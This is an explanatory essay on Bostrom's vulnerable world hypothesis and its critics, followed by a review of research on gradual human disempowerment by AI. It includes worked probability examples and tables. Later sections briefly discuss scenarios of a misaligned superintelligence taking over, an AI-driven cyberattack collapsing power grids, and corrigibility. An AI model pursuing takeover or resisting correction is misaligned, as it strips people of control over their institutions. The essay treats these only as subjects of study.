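Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

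The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In his main example, Bostrom supposes Szilard had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret. The American government might ban nuclear physics, but the dismissed physicists would guess the reason and scientists abroad would find the method themselves. Confiscating the world's glass and batteries would take years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and governments enforce the ban with informers, raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

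The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for the present world order, and it has three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
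- Limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism makes states solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be more than 1.2 billion people, over a thousand times the threshold of a million deaths. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity.

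### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could bring this about, and each has its own example.

"Easy nukes" stands for any technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. What counts is the combination of ease and harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The number of people with the means matters more than the average person's character. If *N* people could carry out an attack and each independently has a chance *p* of doing so, then

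chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p*, the chance that any one capable person causes a catastrophe, is one in a million, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.1% with a thousand capable people, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. Bostrom has some evidence that people who want to cause mass destruction exist, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

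In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, mutual fear could have led two ordinary governments into all-out war, with no fanatics on either side. Nuclear deterrence came to rely heavily on missiles hidden in submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had instead been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever side struck first would have survived more or less intact. He thinks the kind of AI race that Pamlin and Armstrong described might be a real example of this.

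In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than in reality, so the world faces warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful, and clean energy is more expensive. No single driver or factory could ruin civilisation, but a great many of them, each following ordinary incentives and doing a little damage, would together ruin it.

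In "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally starts a process that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Bostrom thinks this is extremely unlikely, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Nine years earlier they had relied on a calculation, which turned out to be correct, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

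### Why the argument turns on institutions

Apart from the strangelets, these technologies are dangerous only in some possible societies. Glass and batteries would not threaten cities if police could stop every bomb-maker, and a safe first strike would tempt nobody if a world body could reliably forbid it. The danger comes from the technology and the semi-anarchic condition together. In Ord's terms, the condition is a risk factor. Removing either the condition or the technology would prevent the disaster. Bostrom considers four remedies in all, and his case for institutions therefore depends on showing that the others fail.

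Halting technology altogether would mean ending invention everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He instead favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous research and speeding up protective research. One of his examples is discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, which would make bomb material cheaper. This approach delays the danger but offers no lasting protection where attack stays easier than defence.

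Changing people's motives would help most where only a few actors matter. The ability to launch a safe nuclear first strike would worry nobody if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would achieve little against nuclear weapons that were easy to make. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would need to devastate civilisation. It might be one or a million, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers covers about 0.3 of one tenfold step, so it averts disaster in about 10% of cases if the range is three steps wide and 5% if it is six.

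That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers at monitoring stations investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Global governance would mean a body that could order every state to give up a weapon and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter cheats, which goes beyond the American plan of 1946.

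| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Essential, since one undetected attacker may be enough | Needed where a state refuses to monitor its own people |
| Safe first strike | Little help, and may make states more dangerous to each other | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Ordinary penalties after the fact would usually do | Needed to stop states from leaving the cost to others |
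| Surprising strangelets | No direct help | Helps only if it makes decision-makers more cautious |

Bostrom concludes that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and so make it safe to continue inventing. The exception is the type he calls "surprising strangelets", in which a technology carries a hidden risk of devastation. He defines this type so that even well-coordinated governments would go ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the harms, and better coordination would not correct that shared belief.

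He also argues that the institutions must exist before anyone needs them. Congress had time to regulate derivatives after the 2008 crash, but governments might have days or hours to respond to a blog post explaining how to make a plague at home. A worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, and an effective treaty could take decades.

This only partly answers the question of which institution is missing. Bostrom specifies two capacities, but not which body would hold them, who would found it or what legal powers it would have. He notes that, for the purposes of his argument, one dominant superpower could provide global governance as well as a treaty organisation could. The word "sufficiently" in the hypothesis is also a problem, because if a catastrophe struck a heavily policed world, a defender could always reply that the world had not moved far enough from the semi-anarchic condition.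 Whether better institutions would change the outcome is hardly an empirical question here, because the answer is already part of the hypothesis, in its "unless" clause.

### Tyranny as the price of safety

Bostrom recognizes that stronger surveillance and global governance may be worse than the danger they are meant to prevent. He says little about the drawbacks because he considers them familiar, but those he lists are grave. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down every dissenter. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no independent countries would be left to show that another way of living worked better. Even a monitoring system that governments built but left switched off would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

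Bostrom offers three replies to the worry about tyranny. Designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. Building a careful system in calm times might prevent people from building a brutal one in a panic. And if some extra risk of tyranny remained, it might be worth accepting. He leaves the overall balance open, and says his argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, which people must weigh against others.

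The economist Bryan Caplan gives more weight to the danger of world government. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he notes that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and asks why the worst of them did not last. The regimes softened after a change of leader, and Caplan thinks the main reason was that senior officials could see freer countries growing richer and happier. Popular misery does not explain the change, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind and risks conquest. A totalitarian world government would avoid both pressures, because there would be no better-run countries for its officials to envy and no rivals to overtake it.

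Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his estimate depends on the existence of other countries. He worries much less about better surveillance because, although it would make dissidents easier to catch, he thinks the danger to such regimes comes from secret doubt among the rulers themselves. By Caplan's account, then, Bostrom's world authority is a greater threat than his Panopticon.

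Bostrom and Caplan also disagreed in correspondence. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might guard against tyranny better than today's divided world does. He also suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest, in which case the world would come under a single authority even if countries had refused to create one. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread any breakthrough too quickly for one country to dominate. He accepted that a world government would begin democratically, but argued that if it later decayed, nobody outside it could help.

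He also argues that totalitarianism can threaten safety as well as freedom. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A world authority that turned tyrannical could therefore become worse at spotting the disasters it was founded to prevent, although totalitarian governments have been good at tasks that brute force can accomplish.

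In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor on the 2008 volume, argues that oppression creates people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance slowly becomes oppressive, it could enlarge the apocalyptic residual it was meant to contain. A novel is thin evidence, and Ćirković himself calls for more research. If he is right, surveillance would affect the rate of attempted attacks, which Bostrom's argument takes as given.

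Ćirković proposes looking inside the urn. Researchers would map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and steer away from dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary. But a good map of black balls would also help anyone who wanted one, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous knowledge in this way.

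None of these critics shows that a permanent tyranny is likely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an assessment by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that establishing one would be difficult, because a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign rivals, domestic resistance and political change. But a world authority of the kind Bostrom describes would already have completed much of the first step.

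### The fragile world

A benign authority with perfect surveillance would still miss disasters that nobody intends. David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that a civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, through the accumulation of white and grey ones. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the systems people depend on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

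His starting point is the arithmetic of dependence. If a system needs all of its parts and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, then

chance that the system fails = 1 − (1 − *F₁*)(1 − *F₂*) … (1 − *Fₙ*)

If each part of a system has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with ten parts and 63% with a hundred. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and distant servers that thousands of other farms also use. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

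Manheim acknowledges that engineers can build systems that tolerate faults, as they do with computer networks. But he expects companies to spend less on spare capacity than society would want, because a failing company bears only its own losses, even though its failure may cause many others to fail. Moderate precautions can even add to the danger, because when failures become rare, people build more on top of the system, which makes the eventual failure larger. By then the old equipment and the people who knew how to use it may be gone.

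Manheim says his argument would be refuted if new technologies in every critical field came to favour robustness over efficiency, if growth made resources so abundant that backups cost almost nothing, or if weaknesses became easy to find in advance. For a total collapse, failures must also spread from one system to another or share a single cause. His examples show dependence and local disruption. The pigment shortage, for instance, inconvenienced car makers but did not threaten civilisation.

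He thinks effective global governance would help with this danger but preventive policing would not, because there is no wrongdoer to catch. A regulator that made firms disclose their suppliers and hold reserves would do more good than surveillance tags worn around the neck, and would threaten liberty far less. Centralisation could be a disadvantage, though, since a single authority imposing one design on every country would make failures more alike.

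### Weighing catastrophe against lock-in

The choice between Bostrom's danger and Caplan's comes down to a comparison of rates. Let *c* be the yearly chance of catastrophe without strong institutions, *r* the yearly chance that remains with them, and *t* the yearly chance that they turn into a permanent tyranny. Over *n* years:

chance of disaster without them = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

chance of disaster with them = 1 − (1 − *r* − *t*)ⁿ

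If the two disasters are equally bad, strong institutions are worth having when they reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than they increase the risk of tyranny (*t* < *c* − *r*). The yearly rates below are invented to illustrate the comparison. In each row, the institutions prevent three-quarters of catastrophes.

| Assumption | *c* | *r* | *t* | Disaster within 100 years, without | Disaster within 100 years, with |
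|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 18% | 14% |
| Tyranny twice as likely | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 18% | 22% |
| Catastrophe a quarter as likely | 0.05% | 0.0125% | 0.1% | 5% | 11% |

Strong institutions are the better option only in the starting case. They would be the worse option there too if permanent tyranny were counted as twice as bad as the catastrophe. That weighting is defensible because a civilisation that loses 15% of its people can recover, while permanent tyranny by definition never ends.

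Spread evenly, Caplan's 25% chance of tyranny over a thousand years comes to about 0.03% a year, far below the 0.15% at which tyranny would cancel out the benefit in the starting case, so someone could accept his estimate and still favour a world authority. He opposes one partly because he thinks the other disasters improbable. On the blog Econlib (2008), he wrote that of all the horrors in the volume only nuclear war gave him pause, and that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own totalitarian scenario. The dispute therefore depends more on *c* than on *t*.

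Timing matters as much. In Bostrom's hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely "at some point", which could be in ten years or a thousand. If the first black ball were 500 years away and the world built its authority now, a 0.1% yearly risk of tyranny would add up to 39% before the authority had prevented anything. If the ball were ten years away, the total would be 1%. Waiting for clear signs of danger before building the authority would reduce the risk of tyranny, but Bostrom points out that the signs may come too late.

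Evidence about *c* is scarce. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also warns against designing policy around very unlikely extremes. A sudden discovery could still happen without such a trend, as easy nukes would have. But without a trend, the hypothesis rests on thought experiments and near misses. Bostrom calls its truth an open question, though he says nobody should be confident it is false.

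If a black ball is within reach, and people can neither avoid it nor defend against it, then Bostrom is right that a civilisation that keeps inventing would need far stronger policing, far stronger global governance or both to survive. It would not follow that such institutions would stay benign, that anyone could persuade rival powers to create them, or that they must cover everything. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures such as background checks in high-risk biology laboratories, better tracking of their materials and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. These would lower *c* a little while adding almost nothing to *t*, so they are worth having even for someone who doubts that the urn contains a black ball.

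## Gradual disempowerment: how institutions could stop serving people

Bostrom worries about institutions too weak to stop an attack, while Caplan worries about a world government that no one could remove. Most of the disasters they describe require someone to do something terrible. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, describes a disaster that could happen without such an act. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they cannot run without them, and that AI could remove this dependence. Institutions might keep working smoothly but serve human interests less and less, until people could no longer change them.

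### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work, both forms of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
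4. Where existing incentives already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others more likely to fail.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable even to feed and protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

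The argument depends most on implicit control. People exercise explicit control on purpose, as when voters remove a government or shoppers switch to a competitor. Implicit control exists because governments and companies act through people, who expect wages and sometimes refuse orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, it collapsed within three days, after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that an automated security force would probably have obeyed.

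Implicit control is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It also supports explicit control, such as voting. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30 in February 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers and factory workers. Historians also cite other causes for the reform, but a government that needed neither soldiers nor workers would have had less reason to grant the vote, and might find it easier to ignore voters later.

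### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that, in the United States, payments for work make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of the economy. Most income therefore reaches people because somebody needs their labour, and businesses must mainly produce things that people want to buy. Wages also pay for most of those purchases, so if labour's share of income fell, consumer spending's share of the economy would eventually fall too.

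Workers displaced by earlier machines found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people at nearly every kind of work, including any new jobs. A manager who would rather keep human staff may have little choice but to automate once rivals have. As wages shrink, companies would sell less to households and more to one another, and the economy would shift towards producing chips, electricity and data centres, though total output could keep growing.

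Regulators that fall behind would speed this up. Employers pay taxes on human labour and must follow laws that protect workers, but few such taxes or laws apply to AI systems. An American employer who pays someone $60,000 a year owes another $4,590 in federal payroll tax, before any health insurance, but owes no payroll tax on a $60,000 software subscription. If lawmakers don't change these rules, companies have a reason to replace people even where people do the job equally well. Kulveit and colleagues also expect students and employers to spend less on training for work that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does, and human skills would decline further as a result.

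*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of everyday chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. During that earlier stage, human labour as a whole would still be valuable, but many individuals could already be losing bargaining power.

### Culture and the state

Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. This gives societies some protection against the worst ideas. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this protection will weaken as AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and discuss, and become an audience themselves. Content could then spread because it suits recommendation software or holds people's attention, regardless of its effect on them. AI companions could also replace friends who would have challenged people's beliefs.

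The effect on individuals is harder to judge. *Who's in Charge?* counts chatbot users as disempowered when an exchange leads them to see reality inaccurately, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Deferring to a machine does not count by itself, since a patient who accepts a correct diagnosis from software has lost nothing. The paper treats these individual cases as less structural and less permanent than the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

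States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, and AI systems drafted laws, processed claims and policed the streets, a government could function with little public cooperation. Elections might continue, but officials would have fewer practical reasons to care about the results, and citizens would struggle to follow decisions that machines had prepared faster and in more detail than any human could read.

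The systems normally correct one another. Governments restrain companies, voters restrain governments, and newspapers tell voters what is going on. In the scenario, these corrections fail together. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying, the resulting laws favour more automation, and media that depend on the same company's software present the change as progress. Citizens who want to stop it must rely on parliament, which depends on the company's taxes.

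### A state that lives on AI profits

An example shows how political influence could shift while a country gets richer. Suppose the country's output is 100, with 60 going to workers, as in the United States, and 40 to business owners. The state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI then doubles output but cuts workers' share to 10%. Apart from the starting share of 60%, the figures are invented.

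| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government's revenue has risen by more than half, but workers have only 14 left after tax, compared with 42 before, so their wages can buy 7% of what the country produces. The state could easily restore workers' incomes and pay for the same public services as before by raising the tax on profits from 20% to about 27%.

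But workers can no longer insist on it. At the start, a general strike would have cost the government 18 in wage taxes and most of the tax on profits too, because idle factories earn nothing. Afterwards, a strike would cost it only 6, because automated production would go on. A single company that earned a quarter of all profits would pay 9, which is 50% more than all the workers together. If it threatened to move abroad unless parliament dropped the tax increase, ministers would have a strong reason to listen.

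Oil states give some idea of what may follow. Kuwait's government gets roughly 90% of its revenue from oil and levies no personal income tax. Its citizens receive free health care and schooling, and most employed citizens work for the state. They are prosperous, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

The wider evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil might have been authoritarian anyway. When they followed individual countries over much longer periods, the link disappeared. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the link appeared only from about 1980, after governments had taken over the oil income that foreign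 companies used to keep. If they are right, the effect depends on whether the revenue frees rulers from relying on their citizens, which is also the mechanism in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

Norway is the obvious counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. Rich democracies adopting AI would start from a similar position, which is encouraging. But Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers, and still taxes their wages, so its experience doesn't show whether its institutions would survive without that dependence.

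The profits in the example still belong to people, and anyone with a pension fund would receive a little of them, so a critic could call this ordinary inequality. In the United States, most people would receive little, because the richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the owners would stay in charge for long. Shareholders who insisted on understanding every decision would lose money to competitors who let AI systems decide, and their legal ownership would protect them only as far as the state was willing to enforce it.

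### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, presents a related theory. It contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) causes sudden ruin, with an "accumulative" one, in which moderate disruptions from many AI systems build up and reinforce one another. These disruptions weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse.

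Her illustration, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER", after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible, and badly secured household devices let hackers into larger networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer believe official information, governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

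Kasirzadeh gives weak institutions a different role than Kulveit and colleagues do. She treats them mainly as a risk factor, because they turn a severe cyberattack into a permanent collapse. Her scenario resembles Manheim's fragile world, except that AI systems actively damage trust and security as well as making people more dependent on technology.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast a shock can spread, but supply chains and economies largely recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a connected world cannot recover. Her reply to critics who find the theory too complicated to test is more useful. She argues that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact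 and to look for early signs of instability.

She proposes that separate bodies watch particular sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. A central authority would supervise the most advanced AI. She asks researchers to pay as much attention to how social harms build up as to how a superintelligence might fail.

### Failure without a rebellion

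People can mean three things when they call institutional failure a grave danger. Gradual disempowerment is the clearest case of the first, in which the failure is itself the catastrophe. In the derivatives crisis, the missing regulator mattered because banks and borrowers then lost money, whereas here the harm is that governments and markets no longer answer to people. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked and none rebelled, deceived anyone or sought power. It also doesn't require a dictator, unlike the lock-in that Caplan feared from a world authority.

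Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify. In one survey, 272 experts rated misalignment and governance failure as separate risks, but Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that become misaligned with the public even when individual AI systems are not misaligned. Gradual disempowerment also does not fit the usual definition of loss of control, because the AI systems need not act against anyone's instructions.

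The institutions already exist, but they lack a rule or body that would keep them dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several, including official measures of how much human influence remains, requirements that people make certain critical decisions, limits on AI systems' power to own property, and taxes on AI revenue to support human incomes and participation. The tax is the easiest to evaluate. In the worked example, it would fully restore incomes, but the state could still ignore the people who received the money. Kuwait's citizens already live largely on shared oil revenue.

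The harm would depend on how far the process goes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but no longer influence events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure food, housing or safety. Absolute disempowerment could kill far more than a million people. Relative disempowerment might kill nobody, and some people would accept it. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent and if a comfortable life without influence meant the loss of most of humanity's potential.

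### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for describing only feedback that reinforces the danger, so that societies slide towards disaster with little opposition. He points to past resistance by the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and by the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun, with hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers struck for 148 days and won contract terms that stop studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička expects skilled professionals to organise better than earlier displaced workers did.

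He also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over its economy. In his view, these differences will lead to different outcomes. Some countries may restrict AI heavily, while others may see open conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside. The mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

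History only partly supports him. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who failed to stop the machines. British workers gained more over the following century through unions and the vote, when factories could not run without them. Hollywood's writers could also withhold their work. As Jedlička notes, Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

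Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still depend on the people who object. That makes the smooth decline in the original accounts less plausible, because job losses on the scale they describe would probably cause trouble long before workers lost their leverage. The trouble may still end badly, since Jedlička concedes that failed uprisings can entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves as earlier ones did, because AI could disrupt the process of correction.

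### Is adoption slow enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes four stages of this change: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change. The last two stages are slow even if the first two are fast. If this is right, institutions would have time to adapt, and the pacing problem would be much less severe.

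Narayanan and Kapoor restated the case in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that companies can release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not mean people use it in ways that change their work. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

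Figures from 2026 show that AI use has spread but still takes a long time to affect results. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use it at least a few times a year and 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code was limiting releases, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

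The evidence on jobs also suggests gradual change, though not for everyone. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that they saw no widespread displacement, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. These young people would ordinarily be learning the skills on which human influence later depends.

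So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right that AI's effects lag behind its capabilities, but it is less certain that the lag will last for decades. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves, although they think the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain even then. In 2025 they considered self-improvement a distant prospect. It looks less distant now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, although people still direct much of the work.

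Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt, but they may not use it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. An agency that takes decades to install new software may take just as long to write new safeguards. The world also had decades of warning about climate change and was slow to act. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe can operate at any speed, and if labour's share of income fell by one percentage point a year, no single year's fall would look like an emergency.

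The deeper disagreement is about whether advanced AI will make human labour superfluous. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will not. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of jobs to consist of working with AI and supervising it. If so, people would keep implicit control in a new form, because companies cannot ignore supervisors they need. Kulveit and colleagues in effect reply that competition will lead companies to remove the supervisors too, once supervisors cost more than the mistakes they prevent. The number of supervisors with real authority to reject a machine's decision would therefore be a better indicator of human control than the number of people using AI.

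### Should alignment come first?

Another objection is that the danger is real but work on it can wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in 2025 by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, describes this argument and disputes it. The argument is that a badly misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while people can use an aligned one to solve the remaining problems, so only alignment needs attention today.

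*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that this danger would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and that people could use powerful AI to respond. For example, an aligned system might warn a government that its tax base was making it less responsive to citizens, calculate the effects of reform and draft the law. A sudden takeover by AI, or a coup by people who control it, might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed, so work on those threats is urgent. The paper adds that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could itself be a grave mistake.

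Whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. In the common, modest sense, an aligned system does what its developer or operator wants. A finance ministry's system would help the ministry, and an AI company's system would help the company keep its taxes low. Every system could be aligned in this sense while ordinary people lost their influence. In a much more ambitious sense, an aligned system serves the considered interests of humanity as a whole. Such a system might well prevent disempowerment, but building it would first require solving much of the political problem of whose interests count.

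Participants in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* on the forum LessWrong have the same disagreement. One writes that nobody would know what to do even if the technical work fully succeeded. Another replies that corrigibility, at least under a demanding definition, would solve exactly the problem of gradual disempowerment. Corrigibility means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. That would help whoever has the right to correct the system, but a displaced worker does not have that right over a former employer's machines.

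Good advice also has to reach someone willing to act on it. Brooksley Born asked the right question about derivatives ten years before the 2008 crash, and Congress responded by stopping her agency from acting. An AI system that recommended a tax on AI profits would face similar opposition from the companies that would have to pay it, one of which might own the system.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that in many cases people should prepare now rather than wait. Gradual disempowerment looks like one of those cases, because wages could lose much of their importance before anyone builds a superintelligence to advise on the problem. In the worked example, workers could win the necessary tax increase most easily at the beginning, when they still supplied 69% of the revenue. International rules on taxing AI companies would take years to negotiate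 even with excellent advice, because governments have to persuade legislatures and one another.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a reason to expect that success or failure on one of these problems makes the same result more likely on the others. If people use advanced AI to improve how societies reason, decision-makers become less likely to mishandle the next problem through ignorance or manipulation. This favours some work that contributes to both alignment and institutions, such as AI advisers that answer to parliaments, courts and trade unions as well as to the companies that train them. Alignment is more urgent because a sudden takeover would leave no second chance, but that does not justify leaving institutions alone until alignment is finished.

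### Would it be permanent?

A long period of bad government is not an existential catastrophe if people can end it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the steps that a claim of permanent disempowerment has to establish. People must first transfer important authority to AI systems. They must then lose meaningful influence as a result, and finally lose every realistic means of getting it back. Evidence for one step does not prove the next. In probabilities:

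chance of permanent disempowerment = P(transfer) × P(loss of influence, given transfer) × P(no way back, given loss)

If the three chances were 80%, 40% and 10%, the overall risk would be about 3%. Raising the last chance to 50% would raise the overall risk to 16%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how someone can find the first two steps quite likely and still think the existential risk is small. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may hand over a lot of work while keeping the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

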